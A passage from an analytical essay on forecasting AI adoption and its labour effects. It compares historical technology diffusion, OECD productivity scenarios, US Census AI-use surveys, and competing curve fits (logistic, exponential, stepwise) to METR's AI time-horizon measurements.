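The spread around the average is very wide. In Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft, which put the average at 47 years, the standard deviation was 39 years, and differences between technologies explained about half of the variation. Newer technologies arrived sooner, and this acceleration began long before computers. *How do new technologies diffuse*, an update for the World Intellectual Property Organization, covers 31 technologies in 139 countries and gives an average of 41 years.

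These lags measure the wait before a country starts using a technology, not the time it takes to climb from 10% to 90%. For generative AI, that wait was very short in many countries, where people could use ChatGPT as soon as it came out, but OpenAI did not offer it in some others, including China and Russia.

A second finding bears more directly on jobs. The logistic curve describes the share of people or firms that use a technology at all (the extensive margin), not how much each of them uses it (the intensive margin). Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies do not spread logistically once the data include the intensive margin. For example, the share of households with electricity cannot exceed 100%, but the electricity each household uses can keep growing for decades.

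Griliches's farmers show the same split on a small scale. Almost none of them planted all their land with hybrid seed the first time they tried it, so the share of Iowa farmers who had tried hybrids exceeded the hybrid share of Iowa's corn. Employers who have tried AI have likewise not handed over much work to it yet.

### Factories that had electricity before they used it well

The electrification of American factories is the best-known case of a long gap between installing a technology and reorganising around it. The first central power stations opened in New York and London in 1881, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories in 1900, according to Paul David's 1990 article on the dynamo and the computer. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes that article at length.

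In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from them down to the machines. At first, owners who bought electric motors mostly kept the shafts and belts and used a motor to turn them. Before the 1920s, factories usually used "group drive", in which each motor turned a section of shaft for a group of machines.

The larger gains came from "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that without heavy shafts overhead, factories could be lighter, single-floor buildings, with machines arranged in the order the work required. One department could also stop for changes without shutting down the rest.

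Owners had known about these advantages for years, but a steam-era factory that still worked was usually not worth scrapping. David added that a generation of architects and engineers with experience of the new layouts had to work out the details separately for many kinds of factory.

Electricity's effect on output came late, then quickly. Manufacturing productivity grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, with growth speeding up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Over the same ten years, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%.

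David and Wright credit electricity with only part of the surge. Power had become much cheaper after about 1914, and the end of mass immigration from Europe had raised hourly wages by 50% to 70% relative to other prices, which gave employers a strong reason to use labour better. It was also a good decade for building new plants.

The adoption of electricity in factories followed a fairly ordinary S-curve. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% that passes through 50% in 1919 and 80% in 1929 has a growth rate (k) of about 0.14 per year and takes about 32 years to go from 10% to 90%. It gives 7% for 1900, which is between David's figure of under 5% and the 10% share of manufacturing power that Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* gives for electricity that year.

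On this curve, a trigger set at 10% adoption would have fired in about 1903, sixteen years before the surge. In Iowa, the same trigger would have given about four years' notice of nearly complete adoption. The level of adoption is a poor guide to the time left unless the speed is also known.

Whether electrification eliminated jobs is a separate question from when it raised output. Damron followed individual factories in North Carolina and found that those that electrified raised their output and average wages, but the effects on workers overall were mixed.

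### The OECD's scenarios of 23% and 40%

The most influential attempt to turn these histories into an AI forecast is *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), by economists at the OECD. It plots the share of US firms using electricity, computers and the internet against the number of years since each became easy to use. The count starts with the electric motor for electricity, the IBM personal computer for computers and the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 for AI. In light of how the earlier technologies spread, the paper sets two levels for AI adoption after ten years, 23% and 40%.

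How fast AI appears to have spread depends on the starting date chosen. Electricity would look slower if counted from the first power stations, and AI would look slower still if counted from the first neural networks.

To estimate productivity gains from adoption, the OECD team adapts Acemoglu's method to each industry. It multiplies a 30% gain on tasks where workers use AI by the share of tasks exposed to AI and the share of firms that adopt it. In an industry such as finance, the team estimates that roughly 50% of tasks are exposed to the language models of 2023, and up to 80% once other software extends those models. The low scenario gives 30% × 50% × 23%, or about 3.5% over ten years, and the high one gives 30% × 80% × 40%, or 9.6%.

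Faster adoption explains only part of the gap between the two results. Raising adoption from 23% to 40% multiplies the gain by about 1.7, and the wider exposure assumed only in the OECD's high scenario multiplies it again by 1.6. Attributing the whole gap to faster adoption therefore overstates its effect by more than half.

Filippucci and colleagues estimate that AI adds about 0.25 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth across the whole US economy in the low scenario and 0.6 in the high one. That is five to twelve times the yearly figure from Acemoglu's estimate. Labour productivity, which also reflects the extra investment, grows 0.4 to 0.9 points a year faster, making it about 4% to 9% higher after a decade.

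In a third scenario, AI helps some industries far more than others. This lowers the national gain because spending doesn't simply move to whatever has become cheap. In US computer and electronics manufacturing, productivity rose by around 800% between 1995 and 2007, while the industry's share of the economy fell from 2.2% to 1.7%.

Like Acemoglu's, these figures are ten-year totals expressed as annual averages, but the gains would not be spread evenly under an S-curve. If adoption rose from 5% to 40% over ten years along a logistic curve with a 100% ceiling, it would reach only 16% in year five, so about two-thirds of the increase would come in the second half of the decade.

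*Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, a 2025 OECD follow-up, models three speeds of adoption: slow, like electricity; medium, like computers and the internet; and fast, like mobile phones. According to a summary by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, projected adoption in 2034 ranges from 30% to about 60% in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany, and from 15% to 50% in France, Italy and Japan. In the United States and Britain, AI adds between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. The top of that range matches the boost from computers in the United States during the 1990s boom.

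These percentages refer to firms that use AI regularly in their core business, across all the tasks where it could help. Very few surveys measure this kind of use.

### How many firms use AI now

The best regular figures for the United States come from a Census Bureau survey that goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI to produce goods or services. The share that said yes rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank.

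That is faster than the OECD's scenarios. A logistic curve with a 100% ceiling that rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 40% ten years later would have reached 7% by September 2025, and one that rose to 60% over the same period would have reached 8%. The comparison ends there because the Census Bureau then changed its question to ask about AI in any business function, such as marketing or bookkeeping.

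Under the new wording, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that 17% to 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averaged the six most recent surveys up to early October. In each size group below 50 employees, 21% to 24% of firms used AI, compared with 41% of firms with 250 or more employees. The national figure was a little under a quarter because most firms are small.

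Rewording the survey question raised the reported adoption rate more than a year of real adoption did. In September 2025, about 12% of the largest firms said yes to the old question. By February 2026, about 30% said yes to the new one. If a law had started a programme when 20% of large firms used AI, the programme would have begun largely because the Census Bureau reworded its question. On 19 October 2026 the Bureau changed the question again, to ask about "Super Intelligence", after an executive order renamed AI in government documents, so later figures may not be comparable with Willison's either.

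Counting firms also understates how many people work somewhere that uses AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the Census data from around the end of 2025, found that 18% of firms used AI, but those firms employed 32% of workers. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the share was 50% to 60%.

Surveys of workers show higher AI use than surveys of firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that about 41% of people surveyed in November 2025 used generative AI for work. Some of them work for employers that haven't adopted it. Bengio and colleagues give a higher figure of 46% for mid-2025, but the gap is more likely due to differences between the surveys than to workers giving up on AI.

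Other sources give far higher numbers. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares three of them and explains why they differ. One is Ramp, a company that handles business spending and can see which of its customers pay for AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) charts the same data, which jumped after ChatGPT's launch and have risen steadily since, much as Bass's model would predict after a strong outside push. The consultancy McKinsey surveys managers, many of them at very large companies. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and Goldman Sachs' *Ninety-three percent report positive business impact* covers small business owners in a network the bank runs.

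| Population | Share using AI | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|
| US firms with fewer than 50 staff, October 2026 | 21–24% | Any business function in the past two weeks |
| US firms with 250 or more staff, October 2026 | 41% | Any business function in the past two weeks |
| US businesses on Ramp, September 2026 | 56% | Paying for an AI product that month |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | 69% | An executive says the firm actively uses AI |
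| Small businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey | 76% | The owner says the business uses AI |
| Organisations in McKinsey's survey, mid-2026 | Nearly 90% | Regular use in at least one function |

None of these figures is wrong, but a forecast that starts from 20% has most of the S-curve still ahead, while one that starts from 90% has little of it left.

Firms have become quite good at predicting the Census figure a few months ahead. A US Bureau of Economic Analysis study, reported by TechInformed, compared the share of firms expecting to use AI within six months with the share that did. In late 2023, growth was about half of what firms had expected. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI, and just over 21% were by the second quarter of 2026. A government could use these expectations as an indicator, though they would give only six months' notice.

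### Any use and heavy use

AI use is shallow by several measures. In the Census data, 57% of firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions. Goldman Sachs found that 14% of the small businesses it surveyed had fully built AI into their core operations. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten executives said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

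Job loss depends on how much work AI does, which is roughly the share of firms using it multiplied by the share of work those firms give to it. Suppose both shares follow the same S-curve towards 100%. AI does 1% of all work when both are at 10%, 25% when both are at 50%, and 81% when both are at 90%.

The product of the two curves starts rising later than either one, but its maximum growth rate is about 18% higher. A chart of adoption alone would show AI well past its slow start while it still had almost no effect on employment, which is close to what the 2026 surveys show.

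The executives in the same survey expect AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% and raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. Neither group has seen a large change yet, so their guesses probably reflect what firms are currently planning.

### Whether organisations set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Tawil counts among the "patient", argued for a slow climb in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the products that companies build on them, people's first use of those products, and the reorganisation of work around them. They think invention may be very fast, but reorganisation is limited by how quickly people, firms and institutions can change. Factories are one of their main examples. They add that where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, firms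 and regulators have good reasons to go slowly.

The surveys fit this account well, with many firms trying AI and few reorganizing around it. The history also fits, up to a point. A farmer could switch to hybrid seed in one spring without rearranging the farm, and Iowa's switch took about four years. A factory owner had to replace the building to get the full benefit of electric power, and that shift took decades. If AI is easy to start using, like hybrid seed, but requires reorganization for its full benefit, like electric power, any use should rise quickly, followed by a slow rise in heavy use.

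People who expect faster change reply that AI needs no new construction, because most offices already have computers, internet connections and software subscriptions, and suppliers can add AI through updates to programs that staff already use. The Census figures support this for first use, at least among large firms, where adoption rose from about 30% to 41% in eight months. But they don't measure reorganisation, and a firm can get an AI button in its spreadsheet software without changing how it works.

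A better reply is that AI can do some of the work of the experts David said factories had to wait for. Dynamos could not help architects redesign factories, but AI can write the code that connects a firm's old systems, organize scattered records, draft new procedures and train staff to follow them. If AI gets good at this work, k is no longer constant, because better AI also speeds up AI adoption.

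How far this goes depends on what is holding firms back. AI can relieve a shortage of technical skill. It does much less to help managers decide who is responsible for its mistakes, renegotiate contracts, and persuade staff to cooperate in a change that may eliminate their jobs.

New firms could avoid part of the problem because they have no old organisation to rebuild. Similarly, many of the fully electrified factories of the 1920s were new. But new firms would still need time to win customers from established ones.

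The evidence so far favours Narayanan and Kapoor on heavy use and their critics on first use. The critics' strongest claim, that AI will speed up its own adoption, is about a stage that most firms have not reached, so the present figures can't refute it. A trigger based on the share of firms using AI would not distinguish first use from heavy use. The number of business functions in which a firm uses AI, or the hours its staff spend with it, would show reorganisation as it began. The Census Bureau has already collected data on business functions once.

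## Why early data cannot show which curve AI is on

An S-curve looks almost the same as an exponential until it nears its ceiling, so a forecaster with only early data can't tell the two apart. The share of firms or workers using AI can't pass 100%, but a time horizon has no such built-in limit. The argument over METR's time-horizon data is largely about whether the data show any sign of a ceiling.

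### How a small error moves the ceiling

Take an exponential path, E = K × e^(k(t − t₀)), with the same K, k and t₀ as the logistic curve in the last section. The logistic formula then becomes

y = E / (1 + E/K)

When E is much smaller than K, the denominator is close to 1, so y is close to E. Rearranging gives the exact ratio, y/E = 1 − y/K. A logistic curve at 1% of its ceiling is therefore 1% below the exponential, and one at 10% of its ceiling is 10% below.

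Suppose the share of office work done by AI follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, and that it roughly doubles each year at first. The true values for the first three years are 0.990%, 1.961% and 3.846%. A statistics office that rounds to one decimal place publishes 1.0%, 2.0% and 3.8%. The only logistic curve that passes through those three published figures has a ceiling of 20%. The table shows what happens if the third figure is slightly different.

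| Third reading | Ceiling of the fitted curve | Forecast for year 4 | Passes 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 20% | 6.6% | never |
| 3.9% | 40% | 7.3% | between years 7 and 8 |
| 4.0% | none (exponential) | 8.0% | just before year 6 |

A third reading of 4.1% would imply growth faster than exponential. The forecasts for the following year are fairly close, which is why short extrapolations often do well whatever curve the forecaster picks. The long-range forecasts differ widely, even though the data behind them differ by only a tenth of a percentage point in one reading.

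METR's readings are much less precise than that. The top of its interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is more than four times the bottom, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth when it changed its set of tasks. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls by a fifth only once the curve has reached a fifth of its ceiling. A horizon that had been doubling every four months would then be eight months from its inflection point.

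### A sigmoid with its turning point in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), of the University of Pennsylvania, think the turning point has already passed. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, they fitted a sigmoid, or logistic S-curve, to METR's published 50% time horizons for 15 models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). Each model was among the best of its time. The fitted curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025.

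METR fitted a sigmoid in its original March 2025 paper and got an inflection point far in the future. Adding eight more months of models moved the estimated inflection point into the past.

Ge and colleagues also built a second model, meant to explain why growth had looked exponential for so long. It treats a model's time horizon as a product:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base term represents what a model can do without step-by-step reasoning, which depends on factors such as its size and training data. The reasoning term represents training that teaches a model to work through a problem in stages. OpenAI introduced this training with o1-preview in September 2024, and the term is zero for models without it. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ weight the two terms. If both terms follow S-curves, the fit puts the inflection point for base capability at 21 November 2024 and the one for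 reasoning at 6 June 2026. On this account, reasoning took over just as progress from base capability was running out, and growth will end unless something else takes over from reasoning.

They support the idea with a theorem about the product of several identical S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product first grows exponentially, then more slowly as each component flattens, and finally stops growing. Its percentage growth rate can only fall, but METR's doubling times became shorter from 2024 onwards, so the theorem alone doesn't describe the data. The fitted model's growth can speed up for a while because its reasoning term starts from zero partway through.

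The paper scores each curve by its mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the curve and METR's horizons. Since the horizons in the data are all under three hours, the errors must be in squared minutes. The last column gives their square roots, in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
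| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

Ge and colleagues warn that the scores are in-sample, meaning they measure how well each curve matches the points used to fit it. This favors curves with more adjustable parameters. They also call the comparison unfair because they fitted the curves in different ways. The last row of the table scores more than eight times worse than METR's exponential, even though its curve includes that exponential as a special case, with γ₂ set to zero. That could not have happened if both fits had minimized squared error in minutes.

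The paper's stated aim was to offer a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth, which it also describes as plausible. A later version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and also calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

### Errors measured on different scales

METR fits its line to the logarithm of the time horizon, so errors of the same proportion count equally. The single sigmoid is fitted by minimising squared errors in minutes, so the newest models, which have the longest horizons, almost entirely determine the fit. For example, a curve that gives GPT-4 seven minutes instead of three and a half is off by a factor of two but adds only about 12 squared minutes to the total error, while a 10% error on GPT-5's 137 minutes adds about 188.

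The same mismatch had already produced a false result in the opposite direction. After METR measured GPT-5 in August 2025, an online analyst claimed that a hyperbolic curve fitted the data better than an exponential. The hyperbola was H = C / (t_s − t)^q, where the horizon H becomes infinite at the date t_s and q controls how abruptly it gets there. The analyst had fitted the hyperbola to the raw horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared both on the raw scale.

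Another writer found the mistake in the published code and refitted the exponential to the raw horizons. The exponential's total error fell from 1.29 to 0.11, about half that of the hyperbola with q = 2. When both curves were fitted to logarithms, the hyperbola did far worse. The original analyst agreed and corrected the post.

Refitting cut the exponential's error twelvefold in that case. In the Pennsylvania table, METR's exponential also has about twelve times the error of the single sigmoid. The data sets differ, so this doesn't prove that an exponential fitted on a scale of minutes would fit as well as the sigmoid. But a mismatch of scales alone can produce a gap that large.

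Under the hyperbola, time horizons would have become infinite in November 2025 with q set to 1, in May 2026 with q set to 2, and in November 2026 with q set to 3. All three dates have passed, and horizons are still finite.

### METR's reason for not fitting a ceiling

METR gives two reasons for not using a logistic curve. It has seen no evidence that growth in time horizons is slowing, and a logistic curve fitted to data from only its left side is unstable, because small differences in the data lead to "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings.

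Whether progress slowed in 2025 again depends on the scale. Measured in minutes, the horizon rose roughly linearly from o1-preview onwards, which Ge and colleagues interpret as the middle of an S-curve. But a logistic curve's percentage growth rate has halved by its inflection point, so under their interpretation the doubling time should have been twice as long by June 2025 as at the start. METR's fit to models since 2024 has a shorter doubling time than its fit to models since 2019, so on this point METR's argument is stronger than the case for a single sigmoid.

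If small errors can move a fitted ceiling by a factor of ten, a logistic fit can't show whether the ceiling is near or far. The absence of a slowdown so far rules out only ceilings close to AI's current level.

### Four paths through the same points

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, measured how poorly the data distinguish between possible curves of AI progress. It uses item response theory, the method behind Ho and colleagues' capability scale, to score each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty. It models difficulty as a linear function of the logarithm of the time people need, plus a random amount, because two tasks that both take people an hour may not be equally hard for an AI model.

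The analyst then fitted four paths for ability over time. One is a straight line, which means exponential growth in time horizon, as on Ho and colleagues' scale. The quadratic path bends upwards, the power-law path can bend either way, and the saturating path approaches a ceiling.

| Path for ability | When AI handles month-long tasks (mean) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
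| Power-law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Saturating | almost never | none given |

All four curves fit METR's data about equally well. Their scores for predicting a result left out of the fit differ by about six points at most, and their predicted success rates match the observed ones about equally closely. But their forecasts differ for tasks that would take a person 125 years, which some forecasters use as a marker for full automation of coding. The mean forecast date for AI to complete such tasks ranges from December 2029 on the quadratic curve to July 2032 on the linear one. The analyst writes, "Your priors rule here," meaning that the choice of curve has to come from beliefs formed before looking at the data.

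(The linear date is a year later than the one that METR's four-month doubling time gave for a working month. The reanalysis probably counts every hour of a calendar month, about 730, instead of 167 hours of work.)

A METR researcher replied that the main analysis left out models from before 2023, and that the linear path and a slightly upward-bending power law would probably fit the whole record best. The analyst added the older models and found that the four scores were still very close. None of the smooth paths fit the jump in pace during 2024 well. The analyst also tried a path that, like the hyperbola, reaches an infinite horizon at some date, but the data barely moved the estimate of that date from the analyst's initial assumption.

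The power-law path in the table was free to bend up or down, and it bent up, so the data gave no support to growth slower than exponential. The saturating path remains possible because the data hadn't reached its ceiling.

### Testing the sigmoid on later models

A forecast with a specific ceiling can be proved wrong, and the one implied by the single sigmoid soon was. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which in this case fell on 6 June 2025. *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post by tdo (2025), gives METR's measurements from around that date as 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. Interpolating between them gives about 1 hour 43 minutes on 6 June, so the curve should level off at a little under three and a half hours.

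| Model | METR's estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from METR (2026), those for Opus 4.6 from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and those for Mythos Preview from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR had published the Opus 4.5 reading in December 2025, but Ge and colleagues' list of models stops just before it. The Opus 4.5 reading is above the ceiling, but its interval includes the ceiling. The Opus 4.6 reading came out eleven days after Ge and colleagues' paper, and its whole interval is above the ceiling.

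The Opus 4.6 figure is uncertain and may be too high. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, warns against taking it literally because METR has so few long tasks with measured human times. In a review of its own method, METR found that using only tasks whose contents aren't public cuts the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. Correcting for errors in the human times as well cuts it to just over five hours under the method that gives the lowest result, which is still about one and a half times the sigmoid's ceiling. METR had also switched to a new set of tasks after producing the data that Ge and colleagues used, but the switch raised its estimate for Opus 4.5 by only about a tenth.

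The base-and-reasoning model is harder to test because its projection stays close to METR's long-run trend until about July 2026 and flattens only after that. That trend was at roughly four hours in early July, assuming it starts from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes and doubles every 196 days. After the reasoning inflection point in June, the reasoning term can at most double the horizon, and the base term can add less than another doubling. By this rough estimate, the model's ceiling is below 16 hours and probably nearer eight.

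Later models have gone past that too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's update of the test, which adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

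METR's original forecast was also much too low. Its trend reached four hours in July 2026, but METR had already tested a model at 16 hours or more in March. Both the trend and the sigmoid underestimated progress over the next year, the sigmoid by more.

The readings are inconsistent with two particular ceilings, but not with S-curves in general. If the time horizon were on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, it would be only 4% below the exponential at 40 hours, a gap too small to detect with METR's margins of error. If the underlying doubling time stayed at 3.6 months, the curve would reach its inflection point less than a year and a half later.

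### Held-out tests

A held-out test, which scores a curve on results that were not used to fit it, can help because it removes the advantage a curve gets merely from having more parameters. METR's review left out one family of similar tasks at a time and found that a simpler model, in which success falls at the same rate for every AI as tasks get longer, best predicted the missing results.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, improved on that model in held-out tests by letting difficulty rise unevenly with task length. They found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential trend, but their result means that it looks smooth partly because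 progress is measured in task length, and the same trend can be uneven when measured in difficulty.

Neither test can distinguish between the four paths, however. The fits don't use release dates, and the paths differ only after the last data point, so hiding a task from the middle of the record doesn't help tell them apart. A forecaster can instead fit each curve to data up to some date, publish its predictions, and score them against models released afterwards. The release of Opus 4.6 happened to test the sigmoid in this way.

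Even then, a single measurement might not start to separate the linear and quadratic paths until around the end of 2027, and only if METR or someone else can measure month-long horizons by then. In the reanalysis, the quadratic path reaches month-long tasks ten months before the linear one. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, the linear path would be behind by a factor of five at that point, slightly more than the ratio between the upper and lower ends of METR's interval for Opus 4.5.

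### Independent measures

Another option is to check whether tests built in different ways agree. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks. It found that the trend's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error would shift the whole trend line up or down. An error that grew with task length would bend the line, and the analysis could not test for one likely cause, that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks.

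Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It found no acceleration on another measure, in which models work without external tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's AECI benchmark had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how reliable the estimate is.

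AI may be improving more slowly at everyday work than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. If those ratios stayed constant, real work would lag the benchmarks by about a year and a half at the current pace. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. If that continues, real work is on a different curve from the benchmarks, not just further back on the same one.

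In one METR task that depends on judgment, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One result at one date can't show how fast the skill is improving, but it is another reason to expect separate curves for skills with checkable answers and skills without them. A forecast of job loss needs both curves, since most jobs use both kinds of skill.

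### Limits on inputs

The most useful information about a ceiling may come from outside the curve. In the office-work example, if the forecaster knows from another source that the ceiling is 100%, the three possible third readings (3.8%, 3.9% and 4.0%) give nearly the same forecast. In each case, the share passes 30% between years 6 and 7.

Nobody knows the ceiling for AI capability, but its inputs are limited. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of METR's data from early 2026, estimates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, accounts for a sizable share of the computing power companies use.

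If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's computing power and grows tenfold a year while the company's total computing power triples each year, its share will be about 3% after one year, 11% after two and 37% after three. The tenfold growth cannot continue through the fourth year, because the share would exceed 100%, even if the curve had shown no earlier sign of bending. After that, the computing power used for reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the total.

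This kind of argument gives a date for a slowdown without fitting a curve to noisy readings. It is only as reliable as the figures for inputs, though, and companies can find other ways to improve their models. It also implies a slower exponential, not a plateau. The 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports is almost exactly a tenfold increase a year, so the predicted slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

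## Stepwise change: breakthroughs, releases and recessions

None of the smooth curves that analysts tried on METR's data fitted the change of pace in 2024 well. A stepwise path allows for sudden changes, but it has no trend to extend from one year to the next, so the forecaster has to estimate how often jumps come and how large they are.

### How random jumps add up

In the simplest model of a stepwise path, which mathematicians call a compound Poisson process, jumps arrive at random and vary in size. If λ is the average number of jumps a year and μ is their average size, then

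expected growth per year = λ × μ

In a hypothetical occupation, AI's share of the work jumps once every two years on average, so the yearly rate of jumps, λ, is 0.5. Half the jumps are 4 percentage points and half are 12, so the average jump, μ, is 8 points. Expected growth is therefore 4 points a year, and a straight-line forecast with that slope would be right on average. But the chance of no jump in a given year is e^(−0.5), or 61%, so in most years the share doesn't change.

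The variance after t years is λ × t × (the average squared jump). Here the squared jumps are 16 and 144, which average 80, so the variance after ten years is 0.5 × 10 × 80 = 400. The forecast for the decade is therefore a rise of 40 points, with a standard deviation of 20. If jumps came sixteen times as often and were a sixteenth as large, the expected rise would still be 40 points, but the standard deviation would fall to 5. On a chart, that path would look like a slightly uneven straight line.

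Averages can also hide jumps. Across 100 such occupations whose jumps are independent, the average share rises by between about 2.8 and 5.2 points in 19 years out of 20, even though the share doesn't change in about 61 of the occupations each year. A national statistic could therefore look smooth while workers in each occupation face sudden change. The smoothing disappears if one event moves every occupation at once, as a new AI model or a recession might.

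If progress comes in random jumps, a jump is as likely after five quiet years as after one. Even if jumps come once a year on average, there is about a 5% chance that a given three-year period will have none, so a government can't conclude from a few quiet years that jumps are rare.

### A jump or a steeper slope

The capability of the best available AI model always rises in steps, because users get nothing new between releases. The size of each step depends on how often they switch models. If time horizons double every four months and a new model comes out every two months, each release multiplies the horizon by about 1.4. A firm that reviews its software only once a year gets an eightfold increase in one step.

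The pace changed in 2024, around the time the first reasoning models appeared. A one-off jump would have put time horizons ahead of the old trend by a fixed amount, whereas a steeper slope would make the lead keep growing. The table compares three of METR's readings with a trend that starts from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and doubles every 196 days. METR changed its tasks between the first two readings, so the leads are approximate.

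| Model | Date | Time horizon | Old trend on that date | Lead over old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 52 minutes | 5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 54 minutes | 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 2 hours 49 minutes | at least 16 months |

The lead kept growing, so the breakthrough looks more like a change of slope than a single step. Ge and colleagues explain it similarly with a product of S-curves, in which a new source of growth takes over from an old one. One such change gives almost no information about how often to expect another, which is a problem for the jump model.

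### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

Some researchers argue that individual abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on tests of simple arithmetic, and scores rose sharply only at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). If abilities really appeared like this, nobody could predict them from smaller models.

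Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness comes from the scoring. Many of the tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. If an answer has ten parts and a model gets each part right independently with probability p, the chance of a perfect answer is p^10.

| Accuracy on each part | Chance that all ten parts are right |
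|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Accuracy on each part rises steadily down the table, but the score for perfect answers stays near zero and then climbs steeply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly with model size.

This reply weakens the claim that abilities are unpredictable, but the jumps can still matter for jobs. An invoice with one wrong digit is of little use to an employer, so all-or-nothing scoring may better reflect the commercial value of the work. Someone who tracks accuracy on each part of an answer can see the rise coming while the share of perfect answers is still close to zero.

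### Jumps in older technologies

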